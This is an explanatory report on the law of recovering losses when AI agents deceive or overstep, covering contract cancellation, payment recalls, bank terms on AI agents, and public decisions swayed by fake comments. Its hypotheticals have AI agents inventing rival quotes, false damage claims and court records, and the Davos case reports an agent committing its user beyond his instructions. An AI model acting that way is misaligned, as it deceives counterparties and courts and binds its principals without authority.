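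Moffatt's case concerned an error rather than proven deception. The claim was for *negligent misrepresentation*, which doesn't require intent to mislead, only a duty of care, a false or misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. The decision's authority is also limited. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Even in this simple case, the tribunal didn't order Air Canada to pay until a year after the airline admitted, in February 2023, that its chatbot had used misleading words.

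The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) proposed a more general rule in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can enact. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The accompanying guide lists factors that help to identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operation and who benefited. All three point to the purchasing company. Under the Model Law, attribution can't be denied solely because an outcome was unexpected, so the company couldn't avoid it by saying that it never expected the agent to lie.

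Attribution establishes only whose statement it was. Fraud also depends on what someone knew, and a company may not know what its agent is telling suppliers. The drafters considered a rule for this problem but left the question to judges. One suggestion had been to infer a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it began operating.

*Quoine* offers a partial answer, although it concerned mistake rather than deception. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its software to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, at about 10 bitcoin each if the Quoine exchange ran short of other orders. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems forced some of its customers to buy at that price, which The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* puts at 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, even though its terms made filled orders irreversible.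 A majority of four judges held it liable, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* describes B2C2's gain as a windfall profit.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because B2C2 had set out to exploit other traders' mistakes. Programs on both sides had made the trades without anyone knowing the terms in advance, so the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer knew. It asked whether he had written the software knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken party would accept its offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake. The court considered the whole period from the programming until the contract was made, so someone who learned of the problem later and kept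 the software running to profit from it could also have the necessary knowledge. It found that B2C2's programmer did not have that knowledge.

If a court applied the same reasoning to deception, a purchasing company that had seen its agent invent quotes in earlier negotiations and left it running would be in a weak position. A company that had deliberately ignored obvious signs of this might be too, because the Singapore Court of Appeal treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge.

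The case is harder when the company had no warning. B2C2's software was *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges could work backwards from a trade to the programmer's choices. In the Business Times article, the chief technology officer of Singapore's government technology agency points out that AI agents mostly don't work that way. Perhaps nobody at the purchasing company or the model's developer chose or foresaw the false quote. A court might then find the statement negligent or even innocent, although a human buyer who sent the same message would have committed fraud. Under the English rules, the supplier's time to cancel would start on the day of signing, and the court could award damages instead of allowing the supplier to cancel.

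The judges in *Quoine* also described a case in which an innocent party keeps the gain. Suppose B tells A something false, and A therefore accepts an offer from C, who didn't know about the falsehood or take part in it. A's mistake doesn't undo the contract with C. If an independent broker's AI agent had invented the rival offer without the purchasing company's knowledge, the supplier might have a claim only against the broker.

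Commentators in 2026 still rely heavily on these older cases. The Business Times article builds its discussion on *Moffatt* and *Quoine*. In *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), Mayer Brown expects new disputes when people buy something because of inaccurate statements from automated customer service. It also expects the companies using such systems to ask the developers to cover their losses, which could add another dispute over fault.

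### The Davos sponsorship

An AI agent can also bind its user, or appear to, without deceiving anyone. In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a businessman in Switzerland and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The agreement went against Heyneman's instructions, and he couldn't pay.

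Heyneman told the organisers, who threatened to bar him from the event. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), which carries a *New York Times* report, says that he eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend. The article doesn't describe a court case or any false statement by the agent, so the incident shows an unauthorised commitment but doesn't prove deception.

Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law is an optional rule for such surprises, though nothing in the report suggests that it applied in Davos. Under the rule, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Heyneman would have had to meet both conditions to benefit. The purchasing company would probably fail the second, because the supplier believed the rival offer was real and had no reason to think the message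 would surprise the company.

### What the supplier can recover on day 40

If deliveries and payments under the supply contract run evenly over its three years, or 1,095 days, then by day 40 the supplier has given up 40/1,095 of its $80,000 discount, or about $2,900. It has not yet given up the other $77,100 or so. If the lie had been discovered on day 1,000 instead, the supplier would already have given up about $73,000.

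Cancelling on day 40 would therefore prevent most of the loss. The rule about impossible returns is unlikely to block the cancellation, because the supplier received money, which it can repay. The company would return the parts it still had and pay the value of those it had used or resold, and the repair shop would keep its parts.

But cancelling would also end the largest use of the supplier's capacity, and the other buyer has already gone elsewhere. The supplier may prefer to keep the contract and claim damages for the discount. The tribunal in *Moffatt* aimed to put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the false statement. For the supplier, that position depends on what the purchasing company would have done if its agent had been honest.

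| Supplier's claim | What it could recover | What it would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the contract | Release from about $77,100 of future discount, and a fair price for parts the company can't return | The false statement led it to sign, and it hasn't affirmed the contract |
| Keep the contract and claim the discount | Up to $80,000 over three years | The company would have paid the full price |
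| Claim for the lost buyer | The extra profit from that buyer | The company would have walked away, and the other buyer would have signed |

The supplier can't recover both the full discount and the profit from the other buyer, because it had capacity for only one of them. If the company would have paid the full price, the supplier would still have turned the other buyer away. If the company would have refused, the supplier could not have earned the extra $80,000 from it.

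To claim for the lost buyer, the supplier also has to compare profits. If the other buyer's order would have earned it $120,000 and the discounted contract earns it $70,000, the loss is $50,000. If the supplier cancels and sells the freed capacity to someone else, it has to count that profit as well. It would need evidence of the lost order, such as a draft contract, emails about price, and a record showing that it refused the order because of the company's contract. A vague enquiry would probably not be enough.

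In *Moffatt*, the claimant had to show that each part of the claim was more likely true than not. The tribunal awarded $650.88, the difference between the $1,630.36 Moffatt had paid and the $979.48 it calculated for reduced fares. Air Canada was best placed to show the true reduced fare but gave no evidence of it, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. A court could draw a similar inference against a purchasing company that withheld its agent's logs. That would help the supplier show what the agent did, but the company's logs would not show whether the other buyer would have signed.

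Proof of fraud can make damages easier to claim. In some American states, the *economic-loss rule* limits non-contract claims for purely financial losses. The ALI Adviser reports that in *Dhital v. Nissan* (2022), a California appeal court let car buyers avoid this rule because they alleged that the manufacturer had fraudulently concealed defects to persuade them to buy. A supplier that could prove only carelessness might not get the same exception. Any damages for the lost buyer would compensate the supplier rather than punish the company, and the buyer could keep its contract with the other seller.

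## Payments and the time in which they can be recalled

Cancelling a contract gives the deceived party a right to its money back, but by then the money may be in another account or another country. The deadlines for recalling a payment through a bank are much shorter than those for cancelling a contract. The figures on how well recalls work come from fraud by people, not by AI agents.

Suppose the purchasing agent tells the supplier that a $12,000 delivery arrived damaged. The parts are fine, but the supplier believes the message and wires the company a full refund.

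### From payment order to spent money

The supplier sends its bank a *payment order*, an instruction to pay. The bank typically accepts the order by sending its own payment order to the company's bank. The two banks *settle* by moving money between their accounts, and the company's bank credits the company. The company can then spend the money or send it on.

American wire transfers follow Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in nearly identical form. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) gives New York's version. The supplier can cancel for any reason before its bank accepts the order, provided the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act. After that, the supplier can cancel only if the bank agrees or a rule of the payment system allows it. If the bank has already sent on its own order, it must cancel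 that one too.

The grounds for cancellation narrow once the recipient's bank accepts the payment order. Cancellation then works only if the order was unauthorised, or if the sender paid twice, paid too much or paid someone who wasn't entitled to the money. Payment system rules can't conflict with this list. The supplier could argue that the company wasn't entitled to a refund, but the supplier sent the payment it meant to send, and deception isn't on the list. Even if the argument succeeded, the supplier would still need the bank's agreement or a payment system rule that allows cancellation without it. A bank that agrees to try can usually charge the sender for its costs, including lawyers' fees, even if the attempt fails.

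These rules mattered in a Pennsylvania case in which a hacker tricked a law firm into wiring $580,000 to a client that didn't exist. *Cancellation And Amendment Of Payment Orders* (Mealey's, 2019) calls the rules "quite bank-friendly".

If a payment cannot be cancelled, the recipient's bank may still freeze whatever remains in the account. Each onward transfer makes this harder, because another bank has to find the money and hold it. When criminals take over a victim's account, they can send the money out in 50 or more simultaneous payments to accounts at several banks, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026).

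Other kinds of payment stop being reversible at different points:

| Payment | Who can reverse it | Within what time | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit card | The card issuer, which takes the money back from the merchant (a *chargeback*) | Federal law gives the customer 60 days from the first statement showing the charge; card networks often allow about 120 days | Unauthorised use; goods that the customer didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed |
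| US bank wire | The sender, until its bank accepts the order; after that, only with the bank's agreement or under a system rule | Often minutes or hours | Any reason before acceptance; an unauthorised order or a listed mistake after the recipient's bank accepts |
| UK instant payment | Nobody by right once the money arrives, though a bank may freeze what remains | Usually seconds | The recipient's consent or a legal order |
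| Cryptocurrency | Usually only the recipient, by sending it back; an exchange or issuer can freeze some holdings | Usually minutes to an hour, until the network confirms the transfer | The recipient's consent or a legal order |

Someone who discovers a lie on day 40 could therefore still dispute a card payment, but would be far too late to cancel a wire.

### Why payments become final

Making payments final protects people who accept money honestly. If a buyer could recall a $20,000 payment for a car a month later by claiming that someone had lied, the dealer would have to wait a month before handing over the car or charge every buyer for the risk. The dealer may also have used the money to pay wages, so fully reversing the payment would mean taking money back from the employees.

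Card payments put more of this risk on the seller. According to a law firm's alert on Mondaq, the merchant usually bears the loss when a US customer successfully disputes a purchase, and merchants with many disputes may face penalties or lose their payment processor. The firm also expects some customers who just dislike what an AI agent bought to claim that the goods didn't arrive as agreed. Making payments easier to reverse helps deceived buyers, but it also gives dishonest buyers, or their agents, another way to get money.

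### How much money banks freeze

Since 2018, a team at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has asked banks to freeze money that victims sent to fraudsters. In 2025 it handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives figures for transfers within the United States, and subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for transfers abroad. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) runs a similar programme with foreign governments and reports the results in its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

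| Programme | Money reported | Money frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, transfers within the US, 2022 | $591 million | $433 million | 73% |
| FBI, transfers within the US, 2025 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| FBI, transfers abroad, 2025 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| FinCEN, transfers abroad, fiscal 2025 | $363 million | $182 million | 50% |

The last two rows may overlap, because the FBI works with FinCEN on international cases. The domestic share has fallen by 12 percentage points since 2022, although banks froze more money in 2025 than in 2022. The 2022 figures come from an earlier edition of the FBI sheet.

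Frozen money doesn't always reach the victim. Of the $182.2 million frozen through FinCEN's programme in fiscal 2025, victims got back $95.5 million that year, about 26% of the amount reported. Some of the rest may be returned later. Since 2015, the programme has returned about 56% of what it froze.

The rates also leave out most online crime. Americans reported more than $20.9 billion in losses for 2025, according to AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026), and the $679 million that banks froze is about 3% of that. Money is probably easier to recover in cases that reach the freezing process, so 58% would be too high an estimate of the recovery rate for fraud in general.

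Speed matters, but the FBI's report doesn't break down its success rate by how quickly victims reported the fraud. The available evidence consists of deadlines and advice:

- **Within 24 to 48 hours:** Citibank's *Event of Fraud* tells clients that this is the ideal time to report, and that the chance of recovery then drops sharply.
- **Within 72 hours:** FinCEN (2026) says it is most likely to stop or recover a wire that victims report to law enforcement in this time.
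- **A 72-hour limit:** ALTA's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), from the American Land Title Association, lists this as a condition for the FBI's international process at the time. The wire also had to be at least $50,000, and the bank had to have started a recall.

Many victims don't learn of the fraud in time to meet any of these deadlines. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% didn't know they were being deceived.

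On day 40, the supplier would be more than five weeks past the 72-hour mark. But unlike most fraud victims, it knows who received the money. The purchasing company is a real business that a court can order to repay $12,000. A quick recall matters most when the recipient is likely to disappear or empty the account.

### Repaying the victim without recovering the money

The United Kingdom has made repayment less dependent on catching the deceiver. Its rules cover *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud, in which a deceiver tricks someone into sending money from their own account. Since October 2024, payment firms have generally had to reimburse consumers who lose money this way through Faster Payments, the UK's main instant payment system. Victims have 13 months from the last payment to claim. Firms can cap reimbursement at £85,000 and can usually deduct up to £100.

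Reimbursement reallocates the loss but doesn't reverse the payment. If a fraudster takes £5,000 and the victim's bank repays £4,900, the victim has lost only £100, but the fraudster still has the £5,000 unless someone recovers it.

Firms repaid victims £316 million between 7 October 2024 and 31 March 2026, according to the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026). That was 88% of the money lost in claims that the rules covered, and the rate was 89% in the first quarter of 2026. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. These figures don't show how much money was taken back from fraudsters.

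Consumers made about 438,300 claims in those 18 months, of which about 301,500 qualified under the rules. A review by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which the PSR published in July 2026, put reimbursement at 97% for claims within the rules and 65% across all claims, up from 54% before the policy. The PSR's 88% is lower than the review's 97% partly because the PSR counts as lost some amounts that firms don't have to repay, such as the first £100.

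Reimbursement can still reduce deceptive gains indirectly, because it gives payment firms a reason to stop fraud before it succeeds. Frontier estimated that the policy cut losses by £73 million a year and prevented nearly 35,000 scams. It found no evidence for the common objection that refunds make customers reckless. Over the first 18 months, firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had taken too little care.

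The supplier might get nothing from such a scheme. The UK rules cover individuals, and small businesses and charities with an annual income below £1 million. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* explains that they exclude card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency. They also exclude civil disputes, and a bank might treat a genuine customer's false damage report as one. The PSR plans to consult on changes in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), but its main concern is the inconsistent treatment of victims.

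### When an AI agent makes the payment

In the United States, a consumer's right to a refund from the bank depends mainly on whether the consumer authorised the payment, not on whether someone lied. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E, protect consumers against unauthorised transfers from their accounts. Regulation E (published in the eCFR) defines these as transfers that someone else initiates without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. If a consumer believes a lie and sends the money personally, the transfer therefore falls outside the definition.

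The definition also excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, says the term covers "a card, code, or other means of access", so it can include a password. According to Mondaq, the law presumes that a customer who gives an agent credentials has authorised its transfers, even if the agent goes beyond what the customer intended.

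Suppose a woman gives an AI assistant her bank password so it can pay her bills. The assistant falsely tells her that it has found a cheaper insurance policy, and pays $900 for one that costs more. On 6 March she discovers the lie and tells her bank that the assistant may no longer make payments. On 7 March the assistant pays another $400. The bank would probably treat the $900 as authorised, but she would have a strong case for recovering the $400.

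Official commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device, such as a password, through fraud. A customer who is tricked into giving a password to a fake AI agent may therefore have more protection than one whose genuine agent misbehaves.

Businesses have less protection, because Regulation E covers only consumer accounts. Article 4A binds a business to a payment order that it authorised or is responsible for under the law of agency. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*, even an unauthorised order can bind the customer if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. An AI agent with the company's login and security codes could pass that procedure.

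Customers have more grounds to dispute a credit card payment than a bank transfer. An agent's purchase counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, but the customer can still dispute goods that didn't arrive as agreed. In the insurance example, paying by credit card might have given the woman grounds for a dispute that a bank transfer would not.

The law is less clear about disputes between customers and the companies that provide their agents. Mondaq expects courts to decide these case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Visa now requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions and keep transaction records. These records could help a customer prove that an agent lied about a purchase, but they wouldn't reverse the payment.

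### The banks' warnings of autumn 2026

In October 2026, several large US banks restricted outside AI agents that log in with customers' passwords. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* links the timing to the launch of Meta's AI assistant Muse. JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup refused to let such agents act in customers' accounts, and Schwab reported blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week to move money. JPMorgan's new terms treat everything an agent does with a customer's permission as authorised by that customer. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said, "There's a liability transfer," according to More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*.

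Wells Fargo chose to let customers use AI agents at their own risk. Under terms effective from 24 November, the bank may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own, according to its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*. In November, Ally Bank warned customers that AI services could misunderstand instructions or take unintended actions, and Chase warned that authorised payments might not be reversible, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

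The banks are concerned partly about security. An agent using a customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank and leaves no separate record, so if money goes missing, the bank's logs may not show which of them sent it. The banks also have a commercial concern, since agents could move customers' savings to accounts that pay more interest. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

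The warnings don't show that agents have already stolen or lost large sums. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* notes that the October reports of agents exceeding their instructions didn't establish any financial losses.

A bank's terms can't remove consumers' rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which prohibits agreements that waive them. Banks also can't use a customer's carelessness to increase the customer's share of the loss from an unauthorised transfer, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. Someone who wrote down a password that a thief then found would keep the normal protection.

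Some of these protections allow for late discovery. When a thief uses a lost or stolen access device, the customer is liable for at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days. Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers* explains that this period starts after the customer learns of the loss or theft, not when it happens. Customers still have to check their statements, because they can become liable for later unauthorised transfers if they leave one unreported for more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement.

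When a customer willingly gives an agent a password, the new terms mostly repeat what the law already presumes. They are easier to challenge if a bank applies them after the customer has withdrawn permission, or if a criminal obtained the password by fraud. Regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation by autonomous software may need clarifying. National Law Review advises banks to make sure customers can actually withdraw permission, for example by changing their login details on request.

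Customers can also limit what an agent could lose before anyone notices. Kiplinger reports a security executive's advice to give the agent a separate account with a small balance. If the account holds $500 and has no overdraft or automatic top-up, a bad payment can cost the customer at most $500, even if they discover it months later.

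## Official decisions made on false information

A payment mainly concerns the payer and the recipient, but a public decision also binds people who took no part in it. Companies buy equipment to meet a new regulation, and the winner of a lawsuit spends the money. The law therefore makes these decisions hard to reopen after a certain point, even when someone can show they rested on a lie. The evidence in this section comes from campaigns and lawsuits that people ran, sometimes with AI tools, not from AI agents that deceived officials on their own initiative.

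### How a public decision becomes final

A challenger usually has to show that the deception occurred, that it mattered to the result, and that the challenge was filed on time. Deadlines differ widely. The law may allow only days to challenge an election, because the winner has to take office. Courts allow more time for challenges based on fraud, and agencies can often change their own rules later.

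| Decision | Usual deadline | What the challenger must show |
|---|---|---|
| A rule made by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 60 days to ask a court to review it | The agency broke the law or reasoned badly, and the error wasn't harmless |
| A US federal civil judgment won by an opponent's fraud | One year | The fraud kept the losing side from presenting its case fully and fairly |
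| A Romanian presidential vote | Three days after voting closes | Fraud that could change who won or who reached the runoff |

An agency that discovers it was deceived can sometimes revisit its decision without a court by starting a new rulemaking. But it then has to find the time, take public comment again and assemble a majority.

### The South Coast vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have had to aim for electric heat pumps to make up 30% of their heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and pay $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold, as Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

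Southern California's air district received more than 20,000 emails opposing pollution rules before its board voted on them. Its agenda items usually attract a handful of comments at most. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick for the campaign. On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

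The volume made staff suspicious, so they contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of disowned messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, since someone surprised to learn of an email in their name may be more likely to answer. The district said it couldn't draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

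Staff also noticed that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and that several messages from the same CiviClick address appeared to be from different people. Advocacy platforms can send messages on behalf of people who have agreed to it, so a shared address doesn't prove forgery.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that AI wrote the letters in this campaign, but says other clients use the company's AI tools. He suggested the three people who disowned their messages might have forgotten them. He wouldn't explain how CiviClick generated the messages or found the senders, citing confidentiality agreements. In *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns and Elections, Klink said the campaign needed "real emails from real voters", and Clevinger said it had contacted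 more than half a million people. About one in 25 of them would have had to send a message to account for the campaign's total.

The use of AI and the lack of consent are separate accusations. A resident who asks a chatbot to write an email opposing the rules hasn't misled the board about her opinion, but a consultant who sends a form letter in her name without asking has, even if no AI was involved. The three denials are evidence that consent was missing, but they don't show who or what wrote the text.

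### Did the emails change the result?

District insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink claimed in the sponsored interview that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", and Clevinger said they had won by one vote. Both had a commercial reason to exaggerate, and the tally doesn't support Clevinger's description. The board voted 7–5 against the rules, so one switched vote would have produced a tie, and two would have been needed for a majority in favor.

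Klink later told the Los Angeles Times that the campaign was an important part of a larger effort, in which almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the board also faced pressure from a federal prosecutor, who had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the board meeting, and many of the opponents worried about costs. Board member Janet Nguyen also cited costs as her reason for voting no.

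The industry had also won concessions before the final vote. The version proposed in October 2024 would have required all heaters in new buildings to be zero-emission by 2026, according to LAist's *As SoCal air regulators try to phase out polluting appliances*. By the time the board voted, sales targets had replaced that requirement. In its statement *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards*, Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supported the rules, blamed the defeat on a months-long misinformation campaign by the industry. This history makes it plausible that the rules would have failed even if no emails had been forged.

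The Los Angeles Times published its investigation more than eight months after the vote. Twenty-two state and local officials then asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. Takemura reported in March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun. In August, a Sierra Club campaigner was still calling for someone to hold "bad actors accountable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026).

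The case did lead to a new state law, SB 1159, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) lists as signed and filed on 30 September. The bill as passed bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency, and it lets agencies treat messages from AI systems differently from messages from people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) explains that California's earlier law against deceptive bots covered only sales and elections. Two civil liberties groups told the committee that the bill would obstruct public participation without doing much about fraud. CiviClick supports the law and says it already complies. If Clevinger is right that AI played no part in the letters, the ban on AI impersonation wouldn't have applied to them even if some were forged.

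SB 1159 doesn't reopen the 2025 vote. The board sent the proposals back to a committee and, as of March 2026, had set no date to reconsider them. The older rules remain in effect, according to South Coast AQMD's *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121*, and the one for water heaters dates from 2004.

The board faces no legal deadline for voting again. A court order cancelling the vote would achieve little, because the older rules would still apply until the board adopted new ones. If deception tipped the vote, those who wanted the proposed rules to fail keep their gain for as long as the board does nothing. Even a later vote in favour couldn't fully undo that gain, since a gas furnace sold during the delay may run for well over a decade. The district had estimated that the proposed rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths by 2053.

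### The net neutrality comments

An earlier, much larger case had shown that discovering fake comments may change little. In 2017 the FCC considered repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all online traffic equally, and received more than 22 million comments. In *Fake Comments*, a May 2021 report, the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million were fake.

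Fake comments came from both sides. Broadband companies funded a $4.2 million campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments supporting repeal. The campaign paid marketing firms to recruit people online, often by offering gift cards or prizes. Most of these firms instead attached comments to names and addresses they already had, and invented records of consent. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments under made-up identities. People did all this with ordinary automation, years before chatbots could write a different letter for each sender.

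The Attorney General had much better evidence than the South Coast district, because investigators could demand company records instead of waiting for people to answer emails. They found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but did not find that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. In 2021, three marketing firms agreed to pay more than $4 million, and in 2023, three others agreed to pay $615,000.

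The FCC still approved the repeal, by 3 votes to 2, in December 2017, about three weeks after the Attorney General at the time had publicly complained of massive identity fraud in the comments. The FCC said it hadn't relied on comments that merely expressed support or opposition. This is a strong legal defence, because an agency has to consider the relevant facts and arguments in public comments rather than count them as votes. A thousand copies of an argument carry no more legal weight than one. There were also millions of fakes on each side, so it would be hard to say which way they had pushed the result.

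A federal appeal court upheld most of the repeal in October 2019, 19 months before the Attorney General published her findings. The fake comments did not decide either of the later changes to the rules. The FCC restored net neutrality in 2024, but only after a change of president had given it a new majority. Another appeal court struck down the restored rules in January 2025 because it found that the FCC lacked the legal power to make them.

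### Judgments obtained by fraud

Courts have a more developed procedure for undoing decisions based on deception. Rule 60(b)(3) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge set aside a judgment because of an opponent's fraud, misrepresentation or misconduct. The losing party must act within a reasonable time and no more than a year after the judgment.

Suppose the supplier from the earlier example sues the purchasing company for unpaid deliveries. The company's AI agent invents a record showing that the parts never arrived. The company's lawyer believes the record and submits it to the court, and the company wins on 1 March 2027. The supplier can still use Rule 60(b)(3) if it discovers the truth in January 2028, but not if it discovers it in April 2028. The one-year limit in Rule 60 starts at the judgment, however well the other side hid the lie, whereas English law starts a fraud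 victim's time to cancel a contract at discovery.

A supplier that acts in time may not have to prove that it would have won. In *Rozier v. Ford Motor Co.* (1978), a widow sued Ford over her husband's death in a car fire and lost. She later learned that Ford had withheld a document about fuel tank designs. The appeals court ordered a new trial because she couldn't present her case fully and fairly without the document. She needed clear and convincing evidence of the misconduct, but she didn't have to show that the document would have changed the verdict.

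Federal courts can also set aside a judgment for *fraud on the court*, with no fixed deadline for doing so. The leading case is *Hazel-Atlas Glass Co. v. Hartford-Empire Co.* (1944). In the 1920s, the Patent Office was reluctant to grant Hartford a patent on a glass-making machine. Hartford's officials and lawyers wrote an article praising the machine and arranged for a union leader to publish it under his own name. Hartford got its patent and sued Hazel-Atlas for infringing it. In 1932 an appeals court quoted the article when it ruled for Hartford, and Hazel-Atlas then paid $1 million to settle.

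Proof of the article's origin emerged in 1941, during a separate government case against Hartford. The Supreme Court set aside the judgment in 1944, 12 years after the appeal court had issued it. Hartford argued that the article hadn't been the real basis for the ruling. The Supreme Court accepted that nobody could measure the article's effect on the judges and declined to try. It reasoned that Hartford had thought the article important enough to fabricate and cite, so Hartford couldn't now claim it had made no difference.

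Few cases qualify for this treatment. Courts generally don't count ordinary lies by a witness, because the other side could have exposed them at trial. Some appeal courts require a deliberate fraud by an "officer of the court", usually a lawyer. The purchasing company's lawyer was deceived too, so the supplier might fail this test even with complete logs of what the agent did.

Rule 60 also preserves a separate lawsuit to undo a judgment, again without the one-year limit. But in *United States v. Beggerly* (1998), the Supreme Court limited such lawsuits to grave miscarriages of justice, so a supplier that lost an ordinary payment dispute would probably not qualify.

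### Romania's annulled election

Courts have occasionally reversed a national vote. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. He had reported no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December.

Two days later, Romania's president declassified intelligence reports on the campaign. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that promoted Georgescu, many of which had become active only two weeks before the vote, and said one person had paid about $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted him. On 6 December the court annulled the entire election. It found that undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI had misled voters and given Georgescu an unfair advantage.

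The three-day deadline for requesting an annulment had passed, so the court acted on its own initiative, relying on its constitutional duty to ensure that presidential elections follow the law. It had to act quickly because the runoff was two days away and Romanians abroad had already begun voting. If it had waited until after the runoff, it would have had to take the presidency away from a declared winner.

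The evidence remains disputed. The intelligence reports suggested that a foreign state was involved and compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere, but contained no conclusive proof that Russia had run it. Later that month, the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced funding for one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu to the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own candidate. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned that courts shouldn't annul elections on classified intelligence alone. It also stressed that violations committed through online campaigning are difficult to prove.

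The annulment discarded more than nine million votes. The outgoing president stayed in office after his term ended, then resigned in February 2025 as parliament moved to suspend him. Large crowds protested, and critics in Romania and abroad accused the court of overriding the voters. In March, election officials barred Georgescu from running in the new election, and the court upheld their decision.

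In May 2025, George Simion, a nationalist backed by Georgescu, won the first round of the new election with about 41% of the vote. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the runoff with about 54%. The court had prevented anyone from taking office through the tainted vote, an unusually complete legal reversal, but it couldn't restore what voters had believed before the campaign.

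### Why influence is harder to prove than a false statement

A record can often settle whether a statement was false. For example, a person can say that they never wrote a letter, and a company's files may show that it invented their consent. But to prove that the statement influenced the decision, a challenger has to establish what would have happened without the deception, which no record contains.

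It is easier to tell whether a lie affected a decision when an official applies fixed criteria to one applicant. In *Maslenjak v. United States* (2017), a case about a woman who became a US citizen after lying to immigration officials, the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to show the lie played a role in her becoming a citizen. A court can decide this by asking how a reasonable official who knew the truth would have applied the law, without reconstructing a particular official's thoughts. The lie played a role if the true facts would have disqualified the applicant.

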